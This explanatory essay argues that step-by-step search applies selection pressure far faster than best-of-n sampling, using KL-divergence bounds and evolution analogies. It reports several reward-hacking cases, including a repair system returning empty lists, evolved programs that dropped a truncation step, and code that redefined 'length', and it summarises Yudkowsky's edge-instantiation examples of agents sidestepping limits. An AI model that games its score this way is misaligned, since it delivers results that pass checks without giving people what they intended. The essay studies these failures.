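# Why step-by-step search builds selection pressure faster than parallel sampling

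## Two ways to spend computation on one problem

Test-time search uses extra computation on a single question after training has ended, without changing the model, in the hope of a better answer. The simplest version asks the model the same question many times and keeps the best answer. The alternative keeps an answer and revises it over many rounds. Both use most of their computation on calls to the model, so a budget of a thousand calls allows a thousand fresh answers or, say, a hundred rounds of ten revisions each. The two methods apply very different amounts of selection pressure, which may affect how far the final answer strays from anything the model would ordinarily write.

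### A program that packs boxes

Suppose a warehouse manager wants a short program that takes a list of parcel sizes and packs the parcels into as few fixed-size boxes as possible. She asks a language model to write it. An automatic check runs each program on 200 test lists and gives higher scores to programs that use fewer boxes. In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) tested FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that pairs a language model with an automatic evaluator, on problems including online bin packing, which is closely related to this task.

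The base model is the model that proposes programs before any selection takes place. It may have had any kind of training, such as the extra training on code that FunSearch's model had, but it does not change during the search. A candidate is any proposed program, answer or design that the check can score. The score is the number that the search maximises. The intended value is what the manager actually wants, which is to fit all her parcels into few boxes on an ordinary working day.

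The score is a proxy for the intended value, and it can be a poor one. This check counts only boxes, so a program that packs no parcels and returns no boxes gets the best possible score. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers who evolve programs, describes a very similar case involving GenProg, a system for repairing code. MIT Lincoln Labs ran GenProg on a faulty sorting program, with tests that measured whether the output numbers were in order. GenProg produced a program that satisfied the tests by always returning an empty list, which has no numbers to be out of order.

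Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a similar case in *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*. They searched for short programs that choose which parts of a long text a language model should hold in memory, with instructions to discard 88% of it. Two of their runs produced programs that scored 95.6 points on a long-text benchmark, suspiciously close to the 95.7 that the model gets when it discards nothing. Both programs had lost the few characters of code that cut a ranked list down to its top entries, so they returned the whole list and kept all of the text. When the researchers restored this code, the programs scored 68.2 and 27.0.

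### Four search procedures

Parallel sampling, also called best-of-n, draws n independent candidates and keeps the one with the highest score.

```
repeat n times, in any order:
    candidate = base model's answer to the task
    record its score
return the candidate with the highest score
```

No draw affects any other, and the thousandth program is on average no better than the first. More draws raise the chance of producing a good answer, but *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) points out that they do not ensure that the selector will pick it. Success therefore depends heavily on coverage, the probability that the base model produces a given good answer in one attempt.

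Hill climbing starts from one candidate and tries to improve it. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) introduces the idea with a network of 50 points that should have as many links as possible but no closed loop of three or four links. A standard approach starts with a random network, adds or removes a link, keeps the change if it raises the score, and repeats until no such change does. With a language model, each small change is a revision to a piece of code.

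```
best = a first program
repeat for T rounds:
    proposal = base model's revision of best
    if score(proposal) > score(best):
        best = proposal
return best
```

A round is one cycle of proposing, scoring and keeping candidates. The system in *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) does little more than repeat this cycle. It is a single script that holds one "champion" program and calls the model once per round, and it broke ten circle-packing records for $28.

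Evolutionary search keeps a population of candidates and varies its better members, so that one dead end does not use up every round.

```
population = a few simple programs
repeat for T rounds:
    parents = members of population, mostly high-scoring ones
    children = base model's variations on the parents
    score the children; throw out any that fail to run
    population = the better programs among old and new
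return the best program found
```

FunSearch repeatedly prompts the base model with two earlier programs, ordered by score, to generate a third. It keeps the programs in separate groups called islands. Periodically, it empties the worse half of the islands and restarts each with a copy of a top program from a surviving island. Its successor, AlphaEvolve, applies the same kind of loop to whole files of code.

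Tree search builds answers in steps, scores the partial answers and extends only the promising ones. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a search over partial reasoning states. Its simplest form is beam search, which keeps a fixed number N of unfinished answers at each step.

```
beam = N opening steps from the base model
repeat until the answers are complete:
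    extend each partial answer in several ways
    score every extended partial answer
    beam = the N highest-scoring ones
return the complete answer with the highest score
```

For the packing task, a step might be one line of code. The manager's check cannot run half a program, so tree search needs another way to evaluate unfinished work, often a second model. Monte Carlo tree search, famous for its use in the game of Go, is more elaborate. *Review of Inference-Time Scaling Strategies* (2025) describes it as a repeating cycle of four steps: pick a promising branch, extend it, simulate how it would turn out, and pass the result back up the tree to guide the next pick.

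Iterated search is any search in which the candidates it keeps shape the ones it generates next. Hill climbing, evolutionary search and tree search are all examples. In practice, most systems combine iterated and parallel methods, because a single round can contain many parallel draws. Georgiev and colleagues ran AlphaEvolve on one mathematical inequality with between 2 and 20 parallel threads, which shared their best results. With 20 threads, it beat the best published bound much sooner than with 2, but used more model calls in total. Although the measurements were noisy, they suggest that on this problem a longer run with fewer threads reaches the same result with fewer model calls.

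### KL divergence, nats and bits

Comparing these methods takes a common measure of selection pressure, which is how strongly selection has shifted the outcome away from what unselected proposals would give. The usual choice is KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence. Let p(y) be the probability that the base model produces outcome y in one attempt, and q(y) the probability that the whole search returns it. Then

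KL(q‖p) = Σ q(y) · log( q(y) / p(y) ),

where the sum runs over all outcomes. In words, it is the average log-ratio between the two probabilities, over outcomes drawn from the search. With natural logarithms the answer comes out in nats, with base-2 logarithms in bits, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

For a small case, sort programs into just two kinds. Half of the base model's programs pack well and half pack badly, and the search draws two and keeps the better one. It ends up with a bad program only if both draws were bad, which happens one time in four. So q is 3/4 for good and 1/4 for bad, and the divergence is

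0.75 · ln(0.75/0.5) + 0.25 · ln(0.25/0.5) ≈ 0.304 − 0.173 = 0.131 nats,

or 0.19 bits. Four draws bring it to 0.46 nats (0.66 bits). No number of draws can take it past ln 2, about 0.69 nats or exactly one bit, because a search that never returns a bad program has still only ruled out half of what the base model does. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, use the same fifty-fifty case to show that a formula in wide use, ln n − (n − 1)/n, can overstate the divergence. They prove that it is an upper limit for parallel sampling.

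Rarer outcomes give bigger numbers. A search that always returned one program that the base model writes once in a thousand attempts would score ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats (about 10 bits). A one-in-a-million program would score 13.8 nats (about 20 bits), and each further bit halves the probability. The score measures only how far the search moves from the base model, not whether its programs are better. A manager who kept the worse of two programs would also get 0.131 nats.

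The baseline for iterated search is still the base model answering the original request once. By round 50, the model is revising a program that it might never have written from scratch. The next revision can be quite likely even though the resulting program would be extremely improbable as a first attempt.

### Edge instantiation and extreme outcomes

A large divergence means that the result is unusual for the base model, but it doesn't measure whether anyone would want it. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky gave a reason for pessimism in *Edge instantiation*, a wiki entry last edited in March 2016. He hypothesised that for most goals people might write down or teach to an advanced AI, the highest-scoring option lies at an edge of the space of options and looks to humans like a "weird extreme". His main example comes from Bill Hibbard's proposal to give AIs the goal of making humans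 smile. Yudkowsky replied that the best plan by that measure fills the reachable universe with microscopic smiley faces, because more smiles fit if each one is tiny.

Yudkowsky credits the computer scientist Stuart Russell with the general mechanism: maximising some features of a solution tends to push unconstrained features to extreme values. In the warehouse example, the manager's score depends on the number of boxes but not on the number of packed parcels, which is zero when the score is highest. Yudkowsky distinguishes this from ordinary vagueness. If an instruction is only vague, a strange result is bad luck, but a process that searches for the highest score will tend to find the strange result every time.

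Yudkowsky also expects simple patches to fail. In his second example, an agent told to fill a cauldron floods the workplace because its score rises with the amount of water. If it is forbidden to move more than 50 kilograms, it builds other agents to carry the water. If it gets full marks for any cauldron with at least four buckets of water in it, it keeps adding helpers to raise its chance of success from 99.9% to 99.99%. The argument assumes that a maximising process will not pick out what people meant unless someone builds it to, and that human values are too complex to write down in full. Yudkowsky had far more capable agents in mind than a program search, but he also says that a system can look well behaved while it searches few options and find strange ones when it searches more, which applies directly to program search.

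Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026) followed 11 mathematicians through more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, they describe reward hacking, where a program scores high without progress on the intended goal, as a frequent failure. In one experiment, the evolved code defined its own kind of list, with a new meaning for "length". An evolving population can also amplify a single such candidate, because its inflated score makes it more likely to be chosen as a parent. According to *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026), its trick can then spread until further search is close to meaningless.

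An extreme outcome is a high-scoring result so unlikely under the base model that it is hard to predict from the model's ordinary behaviour. Testing the base model a few hundred times would give no warning of it. Whether an outcome is extreme is separate from whether it is unwanted. FunSearch used on the order of a million samples to find a set of 512 points in eight dimensions with no three in a line, larger than any known before. That is probably an extreme outcome, and it was what the researchers wanted. The missing cut in the memory programs of Poudel and colleagues was unwanted but not extreme, since a language model could drop a few characters at any time.

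### The argument in five steps

With these terms in place, the case for treating iteration as the thing to watch runs as follows.

1. Parallel sampling buys selection pressure only logarithmically. Each doubling of the number of draws raises the limit on KL divergence by about one bit at most, so the second thousand programs add no more than the second program did, give or take a fraction of a bit.
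2. Iterated search adds pressure every round. Each round selects again, starting from what earlier rounds kept, so the total can grow in step with the number of rounds.
3. Real tasks let those gains accumulate. From an ordinary first program to an excellent one there is usually a path of small improvements, each of which the base model can find and the score can register.
4. More pressure on an imperfect score brings extreme outcomes, and unwanted ones among them. The further a search pushes, the more the result reflects whatever the score left out.
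5. So iteration, more than the amount of computation, decides when test-time search becomes extreme. A manager who spends 10,000 calls on fresh programs will get one that the base model might well have written anyway, given enough tries. If she spends the same 10,000 calls on a thousand rounds of ten revisions, she may get a program that the base model would practically never write, and one that she may not want.

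## Why parallel sampling gains only logarithmically

The claim that parallel sampling increases selection pressure only logarithmically rests on a short calculation. The calculation uses only the order in which the score ranks the answers, and needs no other information about the task or the model.

### The divergence of best-of-n

Give each answer a percentile u, the share of the base model's answers that score no higher. If no two answers ever tie, a single draw is equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n draws lands below u only if all n of them do, which has probability uⁿ. Its density is therefore n·uⁿ⁻¹, while the base model's density is 1 throughout. Averaging the logarithm of their ratio over the winners gives the KL divergence:

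KL = ∫₀¹ n·uⁿ⁻¹ · ln(n·uⁿ⁻¹) du = ln n + (n − 1) · ∫₀¹ n·uⁿ⁻¹ · ln u du = ln n − (n − 1)/n,

because the last integral equals −1/n. At the very top of the scale the ratio reaches n, which is where the ln n comes from. Most winners fall a little short of the top, and that takes off almost one nat. Going from n draws to 2n adds ln 2 − 1/(2n) nats. The second draw adds 0.19 nats, and later doublings add close to 0.69, or one bit.

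Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, derives the same integral another way and shows that for the formula to be exact, scores must vary continuously and no two answers may share a score. Language models don't meet that condition because they write text from a finite set of tokens, so each answer has a definite probability and fills a stretch of the percentile scale. An answer that the model gives 10% of the time fills a tenth of the scale. The density n·uⁿ⁻¹ rises across that stretch, but the search returns the same answer wherever in the stretch the winner lands, so only the average density matters. Merging outcomes in this way never raises a KL divergence and usually lowers it, which is why Beirami and colleagues could prove that the formula is an upper bound and not an equality. Tied scores have a similar effect. If 300 different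 programs all use 431 boxes, the search can't choose among them by score.

The size of the gap depends on how often draws repeat. Beirami and colleagues show that for n draws it is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the model's most likely answer. If no packing program has more than a one-in-a-billion chance of appearing, a thousand draws leave a gap of at most 0.002 nats. But for the prompt "What is the capital of France?", which has a short factual answer, the formula was already loose at about 20 draws. In one of their constructed examples, the model has five possible answers, and the best comes up once in 10,000 attempts. The true divergence levels off early, then climbs again at around 10,000 draws, when the draws start to include that answer. It can never exceed ln 10,000 (9.2 nats), although the formula keeps rising.

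### Pressure is not the same as gain in score

The formula does not include the scores, so it does not measure how much better the chosen answer is. That improvement depends on how the base model's scores are distributed, especially near the top.

Suppose the scores follow a normal distribution. The chance that one draw lands more than k standard deviations above the mean falls roughly as e^(−k²/2). With n draws, the best one typically lands where that chance is about 1/n, and solving for k gives √(2 ln n). The table below gives the correct averages, and for the budgets it lists, this approximation is about half a standard deviation too high. The last column comes from an inequality that Mroueh applies to this problem: if scores have tails no fatter than a normal distribution's, no method can raise the average score by more than √(2·KL) standard deviations.

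| Independent draws | KL bound (nats) | Average best score (standard deviations above the mean) | Most that any method could gain with that KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.8 | 4.9 | 5.1 |

So parallel sampling wastes very little of its selection pressure, but it builds that pressure slowly. The inequality also applies to iterated search, so with scores like these, an average gain of k standard deviations takes at least k²/2 nats whatever the search method.

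Luck shifts the best of a thousand normal draws by only about a third of a standard deviation from one run to the next. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) reports that from about 32 draws onwards, the best score closely follows a Gumbel distribution, the standard bell-like curve for the maximum of many such draws.

The highest scores on real tasks can come close to this model. In *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, Li, Qian and Mou (2026) had a small Llama model complete two partial solutions to competition mathematics problems 5,000 times each, and scored the results with a reward model, a second network trained to rate answers. The scores as a whole were lopsided, but the top fifth fitted a normal curve almost perfectly (R² of 0.996 and 0.999). Li, Qian and Mou use this fit to predict the best score in a large sample from a small one. But a sample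 of 5,000 can't confirm the shape of the tail at one in a million, so the last row of the table is an extrapolation for any real task.

### What each further standard deviation costs

A logarithm has no ceiling. Someone with enough computation might therefore expect parallel sampling to get as far as any other method in the end, and for the score this is true in principle. The trouble is the price. With normally distributed scores, the average number of draws needed to find one answer above a given level is:

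| Standard deviations above the mean | Draws needed on average | Increase over the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 44 | – |
| 3 | 741 | 17-fold |
| 4 | 32,000 | 43-fold |
| 5 | 3.5 million | 110-fold |
| 6 | 1.0 billion | 290-fold |

Each additional standard deviation multiplies the number of samples needed, and the multiplier keeps growing. Cheaper computation helps, but every tenfold increase in samples adds the same 2.3 nats of selection pressure. If a manager can afford a thousand programs today and a million in a few years, the expected best program will improve from 3.2 standard deviations above the mean to 4.9.

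Parallel sampling gains even less when answers are long. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) analyses a simplified case in which an answer consists of m independent parts and its score is their average. The average of many parts is rarely far from its mean, so the number of complete answers needed for a fixed gain grows exponentially with m. For example, if each of 100 parts succeeds half the time, about one answer in 25,000 gets at least 70% of them right. With 200 parts, it is about one in 130 million. As the paper points out, real text doesn't have independent parts, so these figures illustrate the problem but don't predict how many answers an actual model would need. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) accordingly studies best-of-n with a number of draws that grows exponentially with length, which keeps the limit on pressure per symbol constant.

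### Bounded and heavy-tailed scores

When scores aren't normally distributed, the best score can grow more slowly than the table shows, or much faster. By a classical theorem, the best of many draws, suitably rescaled, can settle into only three kinds of distribution. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) applies this theorem to best-of-n. Normal scores belong to the Gumbel class. Of the other two classes, one covers many scores with a fixed maximum and the other covers scores with heavy tails.

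The warehouse manager's score has a maximum if her check rejects programs that leave parcels out, because the parcels' total volume sets a minimum number of boxes. Once the search finds a program close to that minimum, further draws can barely improve the score. The percentile also levels off. The best of n draws has an average percentile of n/(n + 1), and Beirami and colleagues prove that best-of-n beats a single fresh answer with at most this probability, counting a tie as half a win. Ten draws can win at most 91% of the time and a thousand at most 99.9%, so increasing from a thousand draws to a million raises the limit by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

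The best score grows faster with n when the score distribution has a fatter tail. If the chance of a high score falls exponentially, the best score grows in proportion to ln n rather than its square root. With a heavy tail, it grows as a power of n. If the chance of scoring above x is 1/x³, for example, the best of 10 draws averages 2.9, the best of a thousand averages 13.5 and the best of a million averages 135, so every thousandfold increase in draws multiplies the best score by ten. Speed-ups might behave like this, since a program with a cleverer algorithm can run hundreds of times faster than a typical one. The KL bound for a million draws is still 12.8 nats. On such a task, a small amount of selection pressure can raise the score a lot, so the score can climb high even though the KL bound grows only logarithmically.

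It is not yet clear how common such tails are. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) measured the tails of reward models in *Catastrophic Goodhart* and found them consistent with light-tailed error. They also warn that heavy tails are common in real-world quantities and could appear in the scores of future systems.

### Tasks with only pass or fail

Many checks give no grades at all. If the manager's check reported only whether a program passed every test, and the base model passed with probability p on each attempt, then the chance of at least one pass in n attempts would be

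1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each attempt has a p = 1% chance of passing, a hundred attempts succeed 63% of the time and 500 attempts 99.3%. The chance that all n attempts fail shrinks exponentially, roughly as e^(−pn). But the only possible improvement is from fail to pass, so selection pressure stops growing once the search almost always finds a passing program. Always returning one takes ln(1/p) nats, or 4.6 here, whether the search makes 1,000 attempts or a billion. On harder tasks, the pressure needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of attempts needed. Lowering the pass rate from one in a hundred to one in a million requires 10,000 times as many attempts but only 9.2 more nats.

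The formula also assumes that the checker recognises every passing answer. Yano and colleagues used reward models to pick from up to 10,000 answers per problem. Accuracy often rose much more slowly than the chance that the sample contained a correct answer, and sometimes fell as the sample grew because of overoptimization.

### Why averages over many problems follow power laws

Published curves for repeated sampling are usually neither logarithmic nor exponential. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) measured the share of benchmark problems that a model solves at least once in n attempts, and fitted curves in which the logarithm of that share follows a power law in n, so once most problems are solved, the unsolved share falls roughly as n^(−b) for some constant b. *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) derived such a curve by assuming that problem difficulty follows a beta distribution,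 a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1.

The average failure rate falls more slowly than an exponential because the problems differ in difficulty. Take three problems with success rates of 10%, 1% and 0.1% per attempt. After 100 attempts, the chance of still having failed is about 0.003% on the easiest, 37% on the middle one and 90% on the hardest. After 1,000 attempts, the middle problem is almost certainly solved and the hardest is down to 37%. The failure rate on each problem falls exponentially, but the change in the average at any point depends mostly on the problems that are just coming within reach. If the set contains enough very hard problems, these exponentials average out to a power law.

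Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, tested this with data from Pythia language models on 128 mathematics problems and from attempts to make several chatbots answer 159 harmful prompts. On each problem or prompt, the failure rate fell exponentially with the number of attempts, as expected. They also proved that, under mild conditions, the average across problems follows a power law with exponent b if and only if the density of problems with success rate p is proportional to p^(b−1) as p approaches zero. When b is below 1, this density increases as p approaches zero, so very hard problems are concentrated there. Llama 3 8B was the one exception to the power law, and its results are consistent with the proof. Every harmful prompt worked on it within the sampling budget, so it had no tail of nearly impossible prompts, and its average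 improved faster than any power law.

Later papers build on the same account. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) again assumes beta-distributed difficulty, and *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) derives the power law from any distribution of difficulties with the right shape near zero. In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) warn that putting a benchmark's average success rate into 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ gives only an upper limit on the share of problems solved within n attempts. If a model solves half the problems 20% of the time and never solves the other half, its average is 10%, and the formula gives 65% after ten attempts. The true figure is 45%, and it can never exceed 50%.

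Under the beta model, halving the share of unsolved problems takes 2^(1/b) times as many attempts, where b is the exponent. When b is 0.3, that is about ten times as many. These curves describe a set of problems, so they are not evidence that selection pressure on any single answer grows faster than logarithmically.

### Turning the pressure down

In plain best-of-n, the number of draws is the only control over selection pressure. Soft best-of-n adds a second, a temperature λ. It draws n answers as before, then picks one with probability proportional to e^(score/λ). When λ is near zero, it almost always picks the highest-scoring answer, so it behaves like plain best-of-n. When λ is very large, all n answers are about equally likely to be picked, so the result is effectively a sample from the base model.

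Suppose two draws score 0.16 and 0.82. The better one wins 99.9% of the time at a temperature λ of 0.1, 79% at 0.5, and 53% at 5. If all scores lie between 0 and 1, the weights differ by a factor of at most e^(1/λ), so the divergence can't exceed 1/λ nats. At a temperature of 0.5 that is 2 nats, even with a million draws. The ln n limit still applies, so softening can only lower the maximum pressure.

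*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* shows that, at a fixed temperature, extra draws bring the result closer to the distribution with the highest average score for its KL divergence, and that the remaining distance shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of draws. With 100 draws and scores between 0 and 1, any temperature above about 0.27 brings the result within 0.1 nats of that distribution. The average score is lower than ordinary best-of-n would reach with the same draws. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens*, find that this tradeoff is most worthwhile when the score is a poor guide to what people want.

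## How selection adds up over rounds

Parallel sampling gains slowly because every draw starts from the same place. A search that keeps its best answer can start each round from a better place than the last. In 1986 the biologist Richard Dawkins described this difference in evolution as one between single-step and cumulative selection. Single-step selection sorts things once, as waves on a beach sort pebbles by size. Best-of-n is single-step selection, however many candidates it draws. In cumulative selection, whatever passes one round reproduces with small changes, and its offspring go through the next round.

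### The weasel program

Dawkins illustrated the point with a computer program whose target was METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL, a line from *Hamlet*. The phrase has 28 characters, and there are 27²⁸, or about 10⁴⁰, possible strings of that length made from 26 letters and a space. A program that types whole strings at random needs about that many tries on average. Dawkins estimated that his computer would take about 10³⁰ years.

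His other version starts with one random string and copies it repeatedly, with occasional random errors. It keeps the copy that most resembles the target, however slightly, and copies that one next. In the three runs Dawkins reported, the program reached the phrase after 43, 64 and 41 generations. He didn't give the number of copies per generation, but with 100 copies, 43 generations would come to only 4,300 strings.

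The standard objection to the weasel program is that the programmer fixes the target in advance, whereas natural selection favours whatever reproduces better now. Dawkins himself called the example misleading in this respect. The objection is weaker for test-time search, where people choose a goal beforehand. Even there, the weasel program is unusual because its score contains the answer, so nobody needs a search to find it. The warehouse manager, by contrast, can check which of two packing programs uses fewer boxes without already having a good one.

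The example still shows how much keeping partial successes can shorten a search. Both versions type at random and aim for the same phrase, but only the second builds on what it already has. This works because the score counts each correct letter. If the score showed only whether the whole phrase was right, the second version would have no basis for choosing among wrong strings and would again need around 10⁴⁰ tries.

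### Why keeping each success is cheaper

The same reasoning applies to any goal that a search can reach in stages. Suppose there are k stages, and an attempt at stage i succeeds with probability pᵢ. If the stages are independent, a fresh attempt gets through all of them with probability p₁·p₂·…·pₖ. The average number of fresh attempts needed is therefore a product:

(1/p₁) · (1/p₂) · … · (1/pₖ).

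A search that keeps each success only has to repeat the stage it is on. Stage i takes 1/pᵢ attempts on average, so the total is a sum:

1/p₁ + 1/p₂ + … + 1/pₖ.

Suppose an excellent packing program needs five separate improvements, each with a one-in-20 chance of appearing in any attempt. Getting all five at once takes an average of 20⁵, or 3.2 million, fresh programs, while collecting them one at a time takes about 100 revisions. A real step-by-step search will usually need more than 100, because a revision can break an earlier improvement or the score can fail to rise when a new one appears.

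The saving depends on how many stages there are. The table below divides a goal with a one-in-a-billion chance into equally difficult stages.

| Stages | Chance of success per attempt at each stage | Attempts needed on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 1,000,000,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 32,000 | 63,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 5 | 1 in 63 | 315 |
| 10 | 1 in 8 | 79 |
| 21 | 1 in 2.7 | 56 |

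A single halfway point already cuts the number of attempts by a factor of about 16,000. Beyond 21 stages the total rises slightly, because every stage takes at least one attempt. In general, if the overall chance of success is P, the total is smallest when each stage has a success chance of about 1/e, and it is then about e·ln(1/P) attempts. Since ln(1/P) is the selection pressure in nats, this ideal search needs about 2.7 more attempts for each additional nat, while parallel sampling has to multiply its attempts by about 2.7.

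### Estimating rare events in stages

Statisticians have used this idea since the 1950s to estimate the probability of events that are too rare to simulate directly. In multilevel splitting, as *Large deviations principle for the Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Algorithm* (2015) explains, the user wants the chance that a quantity X exceeds a high level a, and sets lower levels a₁, a₂ and so on along the way. Then

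P(X > a) = P(X > a₁) · P(X > a₂ | X > a₁) · … · P(X > a | X > aₙ₋₁).

Each factor is much larger than the final probability, so it takes far fewer simulations to estimate. The method keeps the simulations that passed one level, makes varied copies of them, and checks which copies pass the next. Newer versions choose the levels during the run. *Central Limit Theorem for Adaptative Multilevel Splitting Estimators in an Idealized Setting* (2015) lists adaptive multilevel splitting, subset simulation and nested sampling as names under which such versions appeared in the 2000s.

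*Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case* (2014) says that direct simulation takes a prohibitive amount of computation to estimate a probability p of 10⁻⁹. An estimate with a typical error of 10% takes about 1/(p · 0.1²) direct simulations, or 100 billion. In the ideal case, splitting needs about (ln p)²/0.1², or 43,000. The logarithm is squared because a smaller p requires more stages, and errors accumulate from stage to stage, so each stage also needs more simulations.

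Unlike hill climbing, these methods need to sample the outcomes above each level in the same proportions that the original process would produce. *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2014) describes how Markov chain Monte Carlo, a technique for making random changes without distorting those proportions, can do this. A successful run therefore ends with the same kinds of one-in-a-billion outcomes as brute-force sampling, using a tiny fraction of the computation. Revising programs with a language model doesn't guarantee the same proportions, so the high-scoring programs it reaches may differ from those that a billion fresh attempts would find.

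### An exact case: OneMax

OneMax is a test problem in which a candidate is a string of n bits and its score is the number of ones. The usual algorithm for studying it, the (1+1) evolutionary algorithm, is hill climbing with one proposal per round. It copies the current string, flips each bit of the copy with probability 1/n, and keeps the copy if it scores at least as high.

Suppose s bits are still wrong. The chance of flipping one particular wrong bit and nothing else is (1/n)·(1 − 1/n)ⁿ⁻¹, which is at least 1/(e·n). Any of the s wrong bits will do, so a proposal improves the score with probability at least s/(e·n), the same estimate that *Theory of Stochastic Drift* (2024) uses in its proof. The wait for the next improvement is then at most e·n/s proposals on average. Adding up the waits for s = n, n − 1 and so on down to 1 gives

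e·n · (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n) ≈ e·n·ln n.

Guessing whole strings at random takes 2ⁿ attempts on average. *Towards a More Practice-Aware Runtime Analysis of Evolutionary Algorithms* (2018) gives a more exact figure for the algorithm, e·n·ln n − 1.89n proposals plus smaller terms. For 100 bits, that is about 1,070 proposals, compared with 1.3 × 10³⁰ random guesses. Doubling the length to 200 bits squares the number of guesses but raises the number of proposals only to about 2,500.

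Progress slows towards the end. With 50 of 100 bits wrong, an improvement takes at most about five proposals on average. Fixing the last wrong bit takes about 270, a quarter of the total. According to *Multiplicative Drift Analysis* (2011), the expected time for n bits is of order n·ln n for every linear score, even one in which each bit outweighs all the lesser bits combined.

### A limit that rises with every round

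The chain rule for KL divergence turns this into a general limit on selection pressure. Take a starting program x₀ and call the program kept after round t xₜ. In each round the base model proposes n revisions of the current program. Now compare two versions of the process. The selected version keeps the revision with the highest score, while the unselected version keeps one at random. Let Q and P be the probabilities of a whole lineage, from x₀ to x_T, under the selected and unselected versions. The chain rule splits the divergence between them into one term per round:

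KL(Q‖P) = Σ (average divergence added in round t, given xₜ₋₁), for t = 1 to T.

Within a round, the selected version is simply best-of-n applied to revisions of xₜ₋₁. It therefore adds at most ln n − (n − 1)/n nats. Looking only at the final program, and ignoring the route to it, merges outcomes and so cannot raise the divergence. The limit for the final program is

KL ≤ T · (ln n − (n − 1)/n).

With ten revisions per round, the limit is 1.40 nats per round and about 140 nats after 100 rounds. A thousand parallel samples use the same number of model calls and give at most 5.9 nats. To raise the parallel limit to 140 nats, the manager would need more than 10⁶¹ samples. Doubling the number of rounds adds another 140 nats to the limit, while doubling the number of parallel samples adds about 0.7.

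The division of the budget also matters. For 1,000 revisions in total, the limits are:

| Rounds | Revisions per round | Limit on KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 5.9 |
| 10 | 100 | 36 |
| 100 | 10 | 140 |
| 200 | 5 | 162 |
| 500 | 2 | 97 |

The limit is highest with five revisions per round. With only two, each choice selects so weakly that the extra rounds don't make up for it. Hill climbing can also keep the old program when no revision beats it. If the unselected version can keep it too, the limit is at most ln(n + 1) nats per round for n revisions, or 2.4 for ten, and it still grows linearly with the number of rounds.

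The 140 nats are measured from a program that has gone through many rounds of revision without selection, not from the base model's first answer, which may look very different.

A search can also fall far short of the limit. Always producing the weasel phrase takes 92 nats of selection pressure, because an unselected string matches it with probability 27⁻²⁸. Once the program has reached the phrase, further generations only remove new copying errors, although the limit keeps rising. The formula also gives a minimum number of copies. To reach the phrase reliably within 43 generations, the program has to gain an average of 2.1 nats per generation, which takes at least 23 copies each time.

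Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, derive the same kind of inequality for natural selection. They attribute the rest of the pressure to selection's effect on the route a population takes to its destination. For example, a favoured gene variant may spread much faster than it would by chance, but only its eventual success or failure counts towards the final total.

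### What has to hold for gains to accumulate

The total keeps growing only if changes preserve most of what earlier rounds gained. When 27 of the weasel phrase's 28 characters are right, a copy with a 5% error rate per character keeps all 27 about a quarter of the time. With a 50% error rate, that happens less than once in 100 million copies. A language model can cause the same problem if it is asked to revise a program but writes a new one from scratch. The search then becomes parallel sampling, even though it still runs in rounds.

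The score must also reward partial progress. The manager's box count can do this, because a program that saves one box scores higher than one that saves none. A check that reports only whether a program meets a strict box limit on all 200 lists can't guide the search until some program passes. The box count also can't guide the search toward improvements too small to change it on any test list.

Finally, better variants must keep appearing often enough that the search can find them with the samples it can draw. In OneMax, an improvement is always one flip away, although finding it takes longer and longer. On other landscapes, improvements run out early. *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* (Peck and Waxman, 2025) points out that in a model where every site in a genome affects all the others, a genome of five million sites stops evolving after about 17 beneficial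 changes.

### How much information can a generation add?

Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, defends a limit he first derived in 1995 on how quickly a species can gain information through natural selection. He argues that if each pair of parents has N offspring on average, the species can gain no more than about log₂(N/2) bits per generation in the long run. He measures information in observable traits, so a species that goes from half blue-eyed and half brown-eyed to entirely blue-eyed gains one bit.

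The logarithm arises for the same reason as in best-of-n. In a stable population, two of each pair's N offspring survive to replace their parents, so selection can make a trait at most N/2 times as common in one generation. With 16 offspring, that is a factor of eight, or three bits. Yudkowsky uses this example in *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, but puts the real figure for mammals at around one bit, partly because the survivors aren't always the fittest. All traits under selection share that total.

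The physicist David MacKay reached a very different result in 1999. In his model, a genome consists of G bits, each good or bad. Fitness is the number of good bits, and the fitter half of each generation breeds. The population gains up to about one bit per generation with mutation alone, but it can gain on the order of √G bits with recombination, where each child inherits part of its genome from each of two parents.

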